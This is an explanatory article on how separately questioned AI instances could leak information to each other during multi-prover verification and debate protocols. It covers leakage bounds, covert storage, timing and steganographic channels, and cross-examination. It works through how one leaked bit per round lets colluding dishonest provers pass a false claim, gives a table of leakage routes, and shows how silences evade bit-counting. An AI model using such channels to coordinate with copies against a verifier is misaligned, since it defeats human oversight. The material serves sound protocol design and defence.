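# Covert channels between AI instances questioned separately during a verification protocol

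## Why provers are questioned separately, and what counts as communication

Investigators question two suspects in separate rooms because a joint alibi is hard to keep consistent when neither can hear the other's answers. Even if the suspects have rehearsed, a question eventually goes beyond what they prepared, each has to make something up, and their answers conflict. In the 1980s, computer scientists turned this arrangement into a method of proof with exact guarantees. Some recent proposals for checking the claims of AI systems use the same arrangement, with running copies of a model in place of the suspects.

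A *prover* is the untrusted party that answers questions to support a claim. In the AI setting, the prover is an *instance*, one running copy of a model with its own context (the text it is working from). Two instances may share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The *verifier* is the trusted party, a person or a program, that asks the questions and accepts or rejects the claim. It is weaker than the provers and could not settle the claim alone. The *soundness error* of a protocol is the highest probability with which dishonest provers can get a false claim accepted. A *multi-prover interactive proof*, or MIP, is a protocol in which a verifier questions two or more provers that cannot communicate with each other during the protocol.

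The idea comes from *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson, 1988). The provers have unlimited computing power and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once questioning begins, they can neither send each other messages nor see what passes between the verifier and the other prover. The paper makes the alibi comparison itself, and also describes a bank customer who proves his identity with two cards, which the machine prevents from communicating once he has inserted them. The formal definition requires the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, given suitable provers, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategies the provers use. The bound for false claims is not guaranteed if the provers communicate during questioning.

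A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier of a claim while revealing nothing else. In 1988 the general constructions relied on unproven assumptions that certain calculations are hard. Ben-Or and colleagues removed the need for those assumptions by using two provers who cannot communicate with each other. In their basic step, the verifier tosses a coin privately and shows the result only to prover 1. Prover 1 scrambles a secret bit, using the coin toss and a random number that both provers hold, and sends the result to the verifier. Later, prover 2 reveals the random number so that the verifier can unscramble the bit. To change the bit, prover 2 must give a false random number, and the false number that works after heads differs from the one that works after tails. Prover 2 never saw the coin, so the lie fails at least half the time, and repeating the step makes its chance of success as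 small as the verifier likes. If prover 1 could tell prover 2 the result of the toss, the lie would always work. Only soundness depends on separating the provers, since the verifier learns nothing extra even if they communicate throughout.

### A false claim and two provers

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. Suppose two provers tell a verifier that the vertices of the complete graph on four vertices, which has all six possible edges, can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The claim is false, because four vertices that are all joined to one another need four colours. This is easy to see for such a small graph, but nobody knows an efficient way to decide the question for large graphs, so a powerful prover's help would be useful there.

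*From Assumptions to Isolation*, a blog introduction to the 1988 paper, describes a two-prover protocol for claims of this kind. In a version that is easy to calculate with, each round begins with a fair coin toss by the verifier:

- On heads, the verifier picks one of the four vertices at random and asks both provers for its colour. They pass if their answers are equal.
- On tails, the verifier picks one of the six edges at random and asks each prover about a different end, choosing at random which prover gets which end. They pass if their answers differ.

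Each prover sees only the name of its own vertex. A prover that receives vertex 2 can work out that the other prover also has vertex 2 with probability one half, and has vertex 1, 3 or 4 with probability one sixth each. It cannot tell whether their answers should match or differ in this round.

Without communication, a dishonest prover's answer can depend only on its own question and on what the two provers arranged beforehand. Their strategy therefore amounts to two lists, one per prover, each giving a colour for every vertex.

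If the two lists are the same, heads rounds always pass. But with four vertices and three colours, at least two vertices must share a colour, and since every pair of vertices is joined, at least one of the six edges is bad. A list such as red, green, blue, blue has exactly one bad edge, so tails rounds fail with probability 1/6, and a round as a whole fails with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

If the lists differ at even one vertex, the verifier picks that vertex in at least a quarter of heads rounds. The provers then fail with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 from heads rounds alone. One shared list with one bad edge fails with probability only 1/12, so the provers' best strategy is to use such a list, which passes a round with probability 11/12, or about 92%.

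Shared random numbers do not improve on this. They let the provers switch pairs of lists between rounds, but an average over pairs cannot beat the best pair. Private coin tosses do not help either, for the same reason.

A single round catches dishonest provers only one time in twelve, so the verifier repeats the round with fresh random questions and rejects the claim at the first failure. Dishonest provers survive ten rounds with probability about 42%, sixty rounds with probability (11/12)^60, or about 0.5%, and 159 rounds with probability below one in a million.

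Multiplying in this way requires some care, because the provers can learn from earlier rounds. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, deal with the same worry in a similar protocol. Their bound on a single round holds after any history whatever, so it does not matter what the provers remember, and the result survives even if they talk to each other between rounds. The argument carries over to the colouring protocol, because new questions are independent of everything said before. So long as the verifier collects both answers before it sends out the next pair of questions, the dangerous stretch is the one between a question and its answer. (A verifier that sends all sixty pairs at once cannot simply multiply. It needs a separate and much harder theorem.)

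Removing one edge from the graph makes the claim true, because the two vertices it joined can then share a colour. Honest provers who keep to one valid colouring pass every round. The verifier can distinguish this case from the original only because neither prover knows the other's question. If one prover could send the other a single bit each round, they could pass every round even though the original claim is false.

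### What a second prover adds in theory

Complexity theorists measure the value of separating provers by which claims a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With a single prover, the verifier can check exactly the claims in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with one prover. Babai and colleagues credit it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir.

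Babai and colleagues proved that MIP, the class of problems a verifier can check by questioning two or more provers that cannot communicate, equals NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, so the verifier could never read all of it, but it can still check the proof by cross-examining the provers. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already shown that MIP contains no problems outside NEXP, so the new result settled the exact power of multi-prover proofs. Experts were surprised because they had expected these proofs to be much less powerful.

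Theorists believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved that the two differ. NEXP certainly contains problems that no computer can solve in polynomial time, but Babai and colleagues point out that it is still open whether the same is true for single-prover proofs. The contrast is greater when conversations must be short. Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026) note in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* that two provers keep the full power of NEXP in a single round of questions, while a single prover limited to a constant number of rounds drops to a far smaller class. They also note that provers who communicate freely amount to one prover, so the system falls back to PSPACE.

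A second prover helps the verifier even when both provers are dishonest and have unlimited computing power. Babai and colleagues explain that a single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard, whereas the contents of a written document are fixed before anyone reads it. Two separated provers can be made to behave like a document. The verifier puts all its questions to prover 1, then picks one of them at random and puts it to prover 2, which does not know what else the verifier asked. If prover 1 has been adapting its answers, there is some chance that the repeated question will expose it. The chance may be small in any one round (one over a polynomial in the size of the problem), but repeating the procedure makes detection likely. Ben-Or and colleagues used the same cross-check to show that two provers can do anything that a larger number can.

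These theorems tell a verifier what a perfect wall would be worth. They do not tell anyone how to build the wall.

### Agreement, resemblance and communication

Provers can prepare together without weakening the bounds, because the bounds hold for every strategy that provers can prepare in advance. In the definition of Ben-Or and colleagues, the provers share an infinite tape of random numbers, and Asadi and colleagues remark that the provers can talk freely before the protocol starts. Honest provers also use this preparation. In the protocol of *From Assumptions to Isolation*, the two provers shuffle the names of the colours in a way they agreed on beforehand, so that the verifier learns nothing about the real colouring except that the ends of an edge have different colours.

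The same reasoning covers copies of one model. Two instances with the same weights may well give the same answer to the same question under the same instructions, because they are alike. This can look like coordination, and in a sense it is, but it took place before the first question. Identical instances are a pair of provers with identical lists, which is the best case for the dishonest side, and the 11/12 bound already allows for it. An instance cannot learn which vertex the other received from their being identical or from a shared random seed.

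Resemblance does matter for the design of the questions. Identical copies pass every heads round even when the claim is false, so only the tails rounds can catch them. If a verifier only asked two copies the same question and compared their answers, it would learn that the copies are consistent, which it could have guessed, however well it isolated them. The colouring protocol works because the verifier also asks questions for which no consistent set of false answers exists.

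*Isolation* means that nothing one prover learns or does after questioning begins can affect another prover's answers. If changing only the question put to instance A can change instance B's answer, while the weights, instructions, random numbers and B's question stay fixed, then information has passed from A to B. Otherwise, any agreement between them comes from preparation beforehand or from the instances' similarity. *Leakage* is the total number of bits that pass between provers during the protocol.

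Provers can sometimes coordinate their answers without communicating during the session. If they can work out the verifier's questions in advance, for instance because the random seed was badly chosen, they can agree on all their answers beforehand, so the questions must be unpredictable. Provers that share entangled quantum particles can also coordinate some answers better than shared random numbers allow. Theorists treat that case as a separate class, MIP\*, and a soundness bound for ordinary provers does not automatically carry over to it. Instances on ordinary computers do not share entanglement.

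### Channels nobody provided

In the mathematics, provers are isolated by definition. Babai and colleagues define a prover as a function of only the problem and the conversation it has seen so far, which excludes every other influence. They noticed that the time at which a message arrives, which a real system might reveal, could also carry information, and they say the remedy is to fix the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance. This restriction leaves the class MIP unchanged, but on a real computer, arrival times are only one of many leaks.

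Security researchers had been working on those leaks for years by then. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term *covert channel*. Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and needs to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program could use storage, such as a file left for the owner to collect. It could encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program could detect as a change in speed. Lampson used *covert channel* only for this third kind, channels "not intended for information transfer at all".

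The word has since widened. As Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, tells it, researchers came to count storage channels as covert too, and moved Lampson's legitimate channels under the heading of information hiding. In the wider sense, a covert channel is a means of passing information that was not provided for communication and that the rules forbid. It comes in two kinds:

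- In a *storage channel*, one party changes stored state that another can observe. The state need not be the contents of a file. Millen's example is a disk quota that one program uses up and another finds exhausted.
- In a *timing channel*, information is carried by when something happens or how long it takes. A program that keeps the processor busy makes its neighbour wait, and the neighbour can measure the wait.

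The line between storage and timing channels is blurry. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, says that there is no fundamental distinction in theory and keeps the two names for consistency with the official criteria. Even a timing channel relies on some stored state, if only for an instant. Millen recalls a channel based on the position of a disk arm that combined storage and timing and could equally well be called either.

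*Steganography* is hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary. The two parties are allowed to exchange the output, but not the message hidden in it. Millen's example is a picture in which the lowest-order bits of each pixel carry a text, since no viewer would notice the change. Steganography becomes possible in a verification protocol whenever the verifier shows one prover's answer to the other for comment or rebuttal. Removing direct connections between the provers does not prevent it, because the verifier delivers the hidden message along with the answer.

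Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Gligor writes that as long as programs share processors, buses and memory, covert channels will appear however carefully one specifies the trusted software. Two AI instances on the same cluster share this hardware, and often a file system and a set of tools.

A verifier scheduling the questioning needs to know whether a channel requires the sender and receiver to run at the same time. Lampson observed that a program can read stored data long after another program wrote it, whereas signals sent through system load need a receiver that is running concurrently. Shutting down the first instance before starting the second therefore prevents them from signaling through system load, but whatever the first instance wrote remains.

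| Route | What the provers share | Must both run at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and environment state | A folder, database, setting or quota that one can change and the other can inspect | No |
| Caches | Saved results of earlier work, which make a repeated request faster | No, provided the saved entry survives until the second prover runs |
| Shared tools | A search service, code runner or account that keeps a record of past calls | No if the tool keeps state; yes if only its current load is visible |
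| Timing | A processor, memory bus or network link, or the verifier's own schedule | Yes for contention; no if one prover's delay shifts the other's start |
| Forwarded answers | Text that the verifier passes from one prover to the other | No |

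## What mathematical proofs say about leaked bits

Each of these routes can do harm even at low capacity. In the colouring protocol for the four-vertex graph, separated provers who make the false claim pass a round with probability at most 11/12. If one prover can send the other a single bit per round, they can pass every round.

### One bit per round defeats the colouring protocol

The provers agree on a plan before questioning begins. Prover 1 will answer red for vertices 1 and 3, and green for vertices 2 and 4. It will also send prover 2 one bit indicating whether the vertex it was asked about is in the pair {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Prover 2 will use the same colours as prover 1 for vertices in that pair and answer blue for the other two.

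There are three cases to check:

- The coin shows heads, so both provers have the same vertex. That vertex is in the pair prover 1 signalled, and prover 2 gives the same colour.
- The coin shows tails and the edge joins the two vertices of one pair. One prover answers red and the other green.
- The coin shows tails and the edge runs between the pairs. Prover 1 answers red or green, and prover 2 answers blue.

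The provers pass every time, whether the verifier plays sixty rounds or sixty thousand. One bit is enough for this, even though prover 2 never learns which of the four vertices prover 1 received, which would take two bits.

The trick also works on much larger graphs, including any that can be properly coloured with four colours but not three. The provers start from a four-colouring, put the vertices of the first two colours in one group and the rest in another, and follow the same plan. Red and green are enough to colour each group, which leaves blue for everything outside it. By the four-colour theorem, this covers every graph that needs a fourth colour and can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. With two bits per round, the provers can use four groups, and the test can no longer catch them on any graph that can be coloured with eight colours.

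All of this assumes that a new bit leaks in every round. If only one bit leaks in the whole session, in a round fixed beforehand, the provers are certain to pass that round but get no help in the other fifty-nine, so their chance of passing all sixty rises from about 0.54% to about 0.59%. The effect of leakage depends on its total amount relative to how much checking the verifier does.

### Guessing the conversation in advance

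There is a general bound: if ℓ bits pass between the provers, the soundness error grows by a factor of at most 2^ℓ. Asadi and colleagues use it to show that multi-prover proofs survive some leakage. The argument behind it is older. Jain and Kundu (2021), in *A direct product theorem for quantum communication complexity*, adapted it from work by Laplante, Lerays and Roland. It goes like this:

1. Suppose two dishonest provers, allowed a conversation of ℓ bits, get a false claim accepted with probability p. Any random choices they need can come from numbers they shared beforehand. Given those numbers, each prover's next bit depends only on its own question and the bits exchanged so far.
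2. Now remove the channel. Before questioning starts, the provers agree on ℓ extra random bits and treat them as a guess at the entire conversation, both sides of it.
3. Each prover receives its question and checks its own lines in this script. Would it really have sent these bits, after hearing those? If not, it gives up and answers anything at all.
4. For any pair of questions, only one script passes both checks, namely the conversation that the provers would actually have had. The guess matches it with probability 2^-ℓ, whatever the questions are. When it does, both provers answer exactly as they would have with the channel.
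5. Provers without a channel can therefore succeed with probability at least p × 2^-ℓ. But the soundness error s limits what provers without a channel can do, so p × 2^-ℓ ≤ s, and p is at most 2^ℓ × s.

For example, 160 rounds of the colouring protocol bring the soundness error just below 2^-20, or about one in a million. If ten bits leak over the whole session, dishonest provers succeed with probability at most 2^-10, about one in a thousand. If twenty bits leak, the bound rises to almost 1, so it provides essentially no guarantee.

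No factor smaller than 2^ℓ holds for all protocols. For example, suppose a verifier gives prover 1 a random 20-bit number and asks prover 2 to repeat it. Without a channel, prover 2 guesses right with probability 2^-20. If prover 1 can send ten of the bits, prover 2 only has to guess the other ten, and the probability rises to exactly 2^-10, an increase by a factor of 2^10.

For many protocols the bound is far too pessimistic. In the colouring protocol, one bit is enough to make a round safe for the provers, so they gain nothing from a second bit in the same round. If they send ten bits in ten prearranged rounds, they must still survive the other 150 rounds unaided, which they manage about twice in a million attempts. The general bound is useful because it holds whatever plan the provers use. It covers conversations in both directions, with any number of turns, between provers of unlimited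 computing power.

Jain and Kundu also checked that the argument works when the verifier plays its rounds one after another, as in the colouring protocol. In each round, the provers without a channel guess only that round's bits. Since the next questions are independent of everything so far, the next round is a fresh test even after a run of lucky guesses. The factors for the rounds multiply to the same 2^ℓ.

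### Buying tolerance with repetition

A verifier that expects some leakage can therefore compensate by making the soundness error low enough beforehand. For the four-vertex graph, each round multiplies the error by 11/12, so eight rounds roughly halve it, and the verifier needs about eight more rounds for each leaked bit. To keep the error at one in a million despite 1,000 leaked bits, the verifier would need about 8,100 rounds.

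The number of extra rounds needed to offset each leaked bit rises steeply for larger graphs. If a graph has 1,000 edges and the best false colouring breaks only one of them, a round may catch the provers with probability as low as 1/2,000, and the verifier then needs about 1,400 more rounds for each leaked bit. Complexity theorists avoid this with *probabilistically checkable proofs*, or PCPs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen entries. Converting a claim into this form spreads out any error, so a false claim violates a constant fraction of the checks, however long the claim is.

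Asadi and colleagues combine such proofs with *parallel repetition*. The verifier draws N independent pairs of questions, sends each prover all of its N questions at once, and accepts only if every pair of answers passes. This takes far fewer rounds of messages than asking the pairs one at a time, but the error no longer multiplies across pairs. A prover sees all its questions before it answers any, so its third answer can depend on its seventh question. Raz proved in 1998 that the provers' chance of success still falls exponentially with N, and Holenstein later simplified the proof. If the best strategy for one copy wins with probability 1 − ε, with ε at most 1/2, the best strategy for N copies wins with probability at most (1 − ε^c)^(kN/a). Here c and k are fixed constants, and a is the combined length of the two answers to one copy, plus one, so the bound falls more slowly when the answers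 are longer.

Take a game with a constant chance of catching dishonest provers and answers of constant length. Without leakage, Raz's theorem limits the provers' success probability on N copies to 2^(−c′N), for some constant c′. Now suppose the provers exchange cN bits in total. Provers who can't communicate could guess those bits correctly with probability 2^(−cN), so by the guessing argument, leakage raises the limit by at most a factor of 2^(cN), to 2^(−(c′−c)N). If c is smaller than c′, this bound still shrinks exponentially with N. The verifier can therefore tolerate leakage that grows with the number of repetitions, provided the number of leaked bits stays below a small fixed fraction of N.

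Asadi and colleagues apply this to two classes of problems, NEXP and NP. NEXP covers everything that two perfectly separated provers can prove. NP covers problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as three-colouring. For any leakage ℓ up to a polynomial in the length n of the claim, they build a protocol with two provers and one round of questions that honest provers always pass. The table shows how many bits each protocol needs, where O(x) means at most a constant multiple of x, and includes their two results for leakage in one direction.

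| Problems | Leakage survived | Direction | Length of each question | Length of each answer | Soundness error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP | ℓ | Both ways | O(ℓ log n) | O(ℓ) | 1/2 |
| NEXP | ℓ | Both ways | O(ℓ) × a polynomial in n | O(ℓ) | 1/2 |
| NP | A constant ℓ | First prover to second | 2 log n + O(log log n) | Constant | 3/4 |
| NP | A constant times log n | First prover to second | O(log n) | log n × a power of log log n | Slightly below 1 |

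The main result, in the first two rows, is that two-prover proofs keep their full power under any polynomial amount of leakage but require longer questions and answers. A verifier cannot use the theorems to work out how many repetitions a given system needs, because they state the constants only as "sufficiently small" or "sufficiently large". The eight rounds per bit come from a toy example played one round at a time. Sending all the questions at once would need a separate calculation.

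### Leakage as long as the question

In both of those rows, the questions are longer than the leakage, as they must be. If prover 1 can forward its entire question, prover 2 knows everything a single prover would know after hearing the two questions in turn. The pair can then copy any strategy open to that single prover, so the second prover no longer helps the verifier. Asadi and colleagues note that once ℓ reaches the question length, a one-round protocol can check only what a single prover could prove in a constant number of rounds, which is far less than NEXP. When the questions have length O(log n) and the provers communicate freely, the verifier can check only claims it could have settled alone.

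The question length is an upper bound on the leakage a test can withstand. A particular test can fail with much less leakage, as the colouring protocol showed, and the verifier can only learn that test's limit from a proof about it.

Asadi and colleagues mention one known case in which two provers can talk without limit and the verifier can still check everything in NEXP. In this model, published by Ben-Or, Hassidim and Pilpel in 2014, the verifier exchanges quantum messages with the provers, who share no entanglement and can send each other only ordinary bits. The result depends on the provers being unable to forward the quantum messages they receive, so it does not help a verifier whose questions are text.

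### When bits flow only forward

Suppose the verifier finishes questioning prover 1 before it starts questioning prover 2, as when it runs two instances one after the other. Prover 1 can still pass bits to prover 2, but bits sent the other way arrive too late to help. Asadi and colleagues designed a test for this case.

The claim consists of a long list of entries and many small constraints, each involving k entries. In graph colouring, the entries are the colours of the vertices, and each edge is a constraint with k = 2. The verifier picks a constraint at random and asks prover 1 for the values of all k entries in it. It then picks one of those entries at random and asks prover 2 for its value. It accepts if prover 1's values satisfy the constraint and prover 2's value matches the one prover 1 gave for that entry.

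If ℓ bits may leak, the test needs a large gap between true and false claims. Some list of values satisfies every constraint when the claim is true, but no list may satisfy more than a fraction 1/2^(ℓ+1) of the constraints when it is false.

This works because ℓ bits can only tell prover 2 which of 2^ℓ prepared lists to answer from. Each list satisfies at most a fraction 1/2^(ℓ+1) of the constraints, so all the lists together cover at most half. With probability at least 1/2, the verifier picks a constraint that every list violates. If prover 1 reports values that violate the constraint, the verifier rejects immediately. If prover 1 reports values that satisfy it, they differ from prover 2's list in at least one of the k entries, whichever list prover 2 uses. The verifier asks about such an entry with probability at least 1/k. It therefore catches dishonest provers with probability at least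 1/(2k), which is 1/4 for constraints on two entries.

The four-vertex graph is far from meeting the condition. A false colouring satisfies five of its six edges, but with even one leaked bit, the condition requires that no list satisfy more than a quarter. The original PCP constructions, and a well-known later one by Dinur, cannot reduce the satisfied fraction below 1/2. Bafna, Minzer, Vyas and Yun (2025) found one that can reduce it to any constant fraction while making the claim only slightly longer, and Asadi and colleagues use it for the third row of the table.

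The verifier can reduce the error of 3/4 by repeating the test with fresh questions. The bound holds whatever happened in earlier runs, so forty-nine runs bring the error below one in a million even if ℓ bits leak forward in every run. The colouring protocol, by contrast, was useless when one bit leaked per run.

For constraints on two entries, the guessing argument does at least as well as the one-way argument, and it also allows leakage in both directions. The one-way argument is more useful when each constraint involves many entries. Asadi and colleagues need such constraints for the last row of the table, where the leakage grows with log n while the question length stays proportional to log n. The general method would need questions of length O((log n)^2) to handle that much leakage, though it would keep the error constant.

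One problem Asadi and colleagues leave open is whether a verifier can have both short questions and a constant error. The *Sliding Scale Conjecture*, an unproven statement from 1993, implies that it can, so a proof that no such protocol exists would refute the conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that PCPs can have an error as small as one over a polynomial in n while the verifier reads only a constant number of entries, provided each entry may take more possible values. Asadi and colleagues also believe that their one-way argument should extend to leakage in both directions, but they have not proved it.

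The first and most basic open problem on the list is to find the best trade-off when only a constant number of bits leaks. Some extra length in the questions and answers is enough, but the minimum is unknown. Nobody knows, either, how much leakage it takes before the power of two provers starts to fall towards that of one.

### Earlier bounds from quantum devices

Physicists dealt with limited leakage earlier, in a setting that resembles a two-prover protocol. In the CHSH test, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, an experimenter sends each of two devices a random bit and receives one bit back. The devices succeed if their answers differ when both received a 1 and agree otherwise. Isolated devices without entanglement succeed at most 75% of the time, while entangled ones can reach about 85%. On the usual scale, these limits correspond to scores of 2 and 2.83. A score above 2 proves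 that the answers are partly unpredictable, even to whoever built the devices, but only if the devices cannot communicate. An experimenter can then extract certified random numbers or secret keys from the answers.

Perfect isolation made experiments slow. In *Device-Independent Randomness Generation in the Presence of Weak Cross-Talk*, Silman, Pironio and Massar (2012) point to an experiment with ions in separate traps that ran at about a thousandth of a cycle per second, while devices sharing one chip could run at a thousand or more. They measure cross-talk with a number χ, which limits how far the devices' joint behaviour may depart from that of two independent devices. It ranges from 0 for isolated devices to 1 for no restriction. Their guarantee weakens gradually as χ rises. In one version of the bound, the experimenter subtracts 16χ from the observed score, treats the devices as isolated,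 and adds χ to the probability that an adversary guesses the answers.

One worked example uses a real device, two superconducting qubits 3.1 mm apart on a chip. The cross-talk χ, estimated from the physics of the readout, was 0.0030, and the reported score was 2.0732. Even with that cross-talk, nobody could predict the pair of answers more than 98.3% of the time. Each run yields only a little randomness, but it adds up over many runs.

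Jain and Kundu measure leakage in bits, as Asadi and colleagues do later. In their method for distributing a secret key, played one round at a time, each leaked bit shortens the key by one bit. They also analyse a test in which two provers try to prove to a verifier that they share entanglement. For any target error λ, they give a version that stays sound when provers without entanglement exchange up to a constant multiple of log(1/λ) bits, the kind of trade-off the 2^ℓ bound suggests. The original security proofs for recent experiments had assumed no leakage, so Tan (2023), in *Robustness of implemented device-independent protocols against constrained leakage*, estimated how much leakage those experiments could have tolerated while still producing a key.

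Two recent papers model leakage as a noisy copy of the question and reach conclusions that look contradictory. In *Device-independent quantum cryptography with input leakage*, Zapatero and Curty (2026) suppose that a guess at each device's question reaches both devices and the source that supplies them. If the guess is wrong 29.3% of the time or less, the CHSH score cannot certify anything. A guess that is wrong 29.3% of the time carries only about an eighth of a bit. In *Quantum Nonlocality and Device-Independent Randomness are Robust to Noisy Signaling Channels*, Sengupta and Wooltorton (2026) find tests that still detect entanglement when one device receives an almost perfect copy of the other's question.

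The main difference is that Zapatero and Curty keep the standard CHSH score as their test, whereas Sengupta and Wooltorton work out exactly what unentangled devices could achieve with the leak and choose tests that require more than that. Sengupta and Wooltorton also cite a result by Toner and Bacon that matches the colouring example, in which one bit of communication is enough for unentangled devices to imitate every result of a standard class of measurements on a maximally entangled pair. How much leakage it takes to defeat a test depends heavily on what the verifier asks.

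These researchers must each assume a limit on the amount of leakage before they can prove anything, and this part of their work carries over to AI instances.

### What counts towards the limit

Asadi and colleagues suggest that real applications may not need to separate provers in space if their communication has a predetermined bound. That bound has to hold for the whole protocol and cover every route the provers could communicate through. It also has to limit the information they exchange, which can be much more than a log of their messages shows.

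In the colouring protocol, the provers could agree that silence means {1, 2} and a signal means {3, 4}. Prover 1 would then send a signal in only about half the rounds, and the pair would still pass every round. A verifier that counted thirty signals in sixty rounds would record thirty leaked bits instead of sixty, because it would miss the bit conveyed by each silence.

*Communication Complexity With Synchronized Clocks*, by Impagliazzo and Williams, studies this effect for two parties who share a clock and may choose at each step whether to send a bit. A party can convey k bits by sending a single bit if it has about 2^k time steps to choose from, so one signal that could arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments carries ten bits. The paper also proves that timing can multiply the information carried by each sent bit only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the time available.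 If the parties send b bits over t time steps, they could have done the same task with ordinary messages totalling at most a constant multiple of b × (1 + log(t/b)) bits.

The guessing argument shows how to count leaked bits correctly. Its factor of 2^ℓ is the number of conversations the provers might have had, and the proof fixes the length of the conversation in advance so that silence cannot carry extra information. On a real channel, the verifier has to count every distinguishable history, including those in which nothing happens, and take the base-2 logarithm to get the number of bits. Up to ten identical signals, placed anywhere in sixty rounds, allow about 93 billion histories. This amounts to about 36 bits, enough to make the bound worthless for sixty rounds of the colouring protocol.

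The provers' answers cannot set an upper limit on how many bits leaked because, as Silman and colleagues point out, devices that communicate can reproduce any set of results. The data can reveal some leakage, for instance when one device's answers shift with the other's questions, but this only shows the minimum amount that leaked. In the colouring protocol, provers that leak one bit per round produce the same flawless record as honest provers with a true claim. Silman and colleagues add that the data cannot establish perfect isolation either, so any claim of it depends on trusting some assumption about the devices or some external hardware.

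## Which protocol designs need isolation, and which break it themselves

A verifier can find some leaks without inspecting hardware. It can write the protocol as a schedule, list what each prover has seen before giving each answer, and check whether anything on that list would change if another prover received a different question or gave a different answer. Some published designs fail this check. Others don't need to pass it because they rely on something other than isolation, such as an honest opponent.

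### Questioning a copy that missed the rest of the argument

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the scheme in 2018, let both debaters read everything. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. The debaters narrow their disagreement one step at a time, and the judge checks only the final point.

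In *Writeup*, a report on debates between people run at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could exploit an ambiguous word. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It splits this into two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each list looks reasonable on its own, and a judge who follows only one half never sees that the debater counted 5 twice.

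Their remedy was *cross-examination*. The opponent may put a question to an earlier version of the debater and quote the answer to the judge. With an AI debater this is easy to arrange in principle. Someone restores a copy of the model with the transcript as it stood when the debater made its claim, and the opponent asks the copy whether "between" includes the endpoints. If the copy counts only the upper endpoint, the second half contains one prime instead of two. If it counts only the lower endpoint, the first half contains two instead of three. If it counts neither, both halves are wrong, and if it counts both, the number 5 belongs to each half and the sum fails. Each answer exposes an error in the argument that the opponent can attack.

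The copy must not receive any information from after the moment to which it was restored, including which half is in dispute, what the debater has said since, and what the opponent has asked other copies. Even one bit indicating which half the judge is looking at would let it choose the convenient reading. Information may leave the copy, since everyone reads its answer once it is in the transcript. The copy's resemblance to the debater is not a problem, because the answer binds the debater by being what the debater would have said.

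The claim that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP rests on the same idea. Suppose a debater claims that an enormous logical formula can be satisfied, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies every clause. A short description generates the formula, but it has more variables than anyone could write down, and each clause involves three of them. In an ordinary debate, a liar can wait for the opponent to point at a clause and then pick three values that satisfy it. With cross-examination, the opponent asks three fresh copies of the debater for one variable each. A copy that sees only the name of its variable cannot fit its answer to the clause. The answers that copies would give about every variable therefore make up one fixed assignment, and if the claim is false, that assignment violates some clause. The opponent names that clause,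 and the judge checks its three values.

Besides separation, cross-examination needs an opponent that is able to find the violated clause among exponentially many and is motivated to do so. Babai and colleagues needed no such opponent to prove that MIP equals NEXP, because their verifier finds the inconsistency itself with random questions, even if both provers are lying together. However, their proof rewrites the claim as algebra, which stops working when the computation consults an *oracle*, a source of answers that nobody can see inside, such as human judgment. The result for cross-examination still holds with an oracle, but it is unclear whether real debaters could play well enough. A dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that neither side knows where the flaw is, a problem Barnes and colleagues left open.

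The question itself can also leak information. In the formal version, the copy receives only the name of a variable. In English, the opponent writes the question after reading the later discussion, and from a question like "does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" the copy can tell which half is in dispute. An opponent who wants to win will avoid such hints, so this part of the isolation depends on the debaters actually competing. A copy that can predict where the debate will go can work out what is in dispute without a hint.

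People cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so one version for human debaters used teams of two, with the second player standing in for the earlier copy. Readers of the write-up noticed that this created a new channel between teammates. Calling for a cross-examination gave the caller's partner more of the context, so a debater in trouble could call for one just to update the partner.

### Two separated provers in an experiment

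*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies whether neural networks can learn to act as provers and verifiers. It describes each protocol as a game in which agents send messages through channels and see only the messages in channels they belong to. In the multi-prover variant, mnip, the verifier questions two provers through separate channels. Both provers aim to get the claim accepted, whether or not it is true.

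Valid multi-prover proofs provably correspond to a type of equilibrium in this game. The verifier commits to a questioning strategy, and the provers then choose their best joint reply, which may use a plan and a random signal they shared beforehand. The proof can treat the two provers as one player because they share a goal, but each still answers without seeing the other's conversation. The theorem assumes this isolation through the channel rule.

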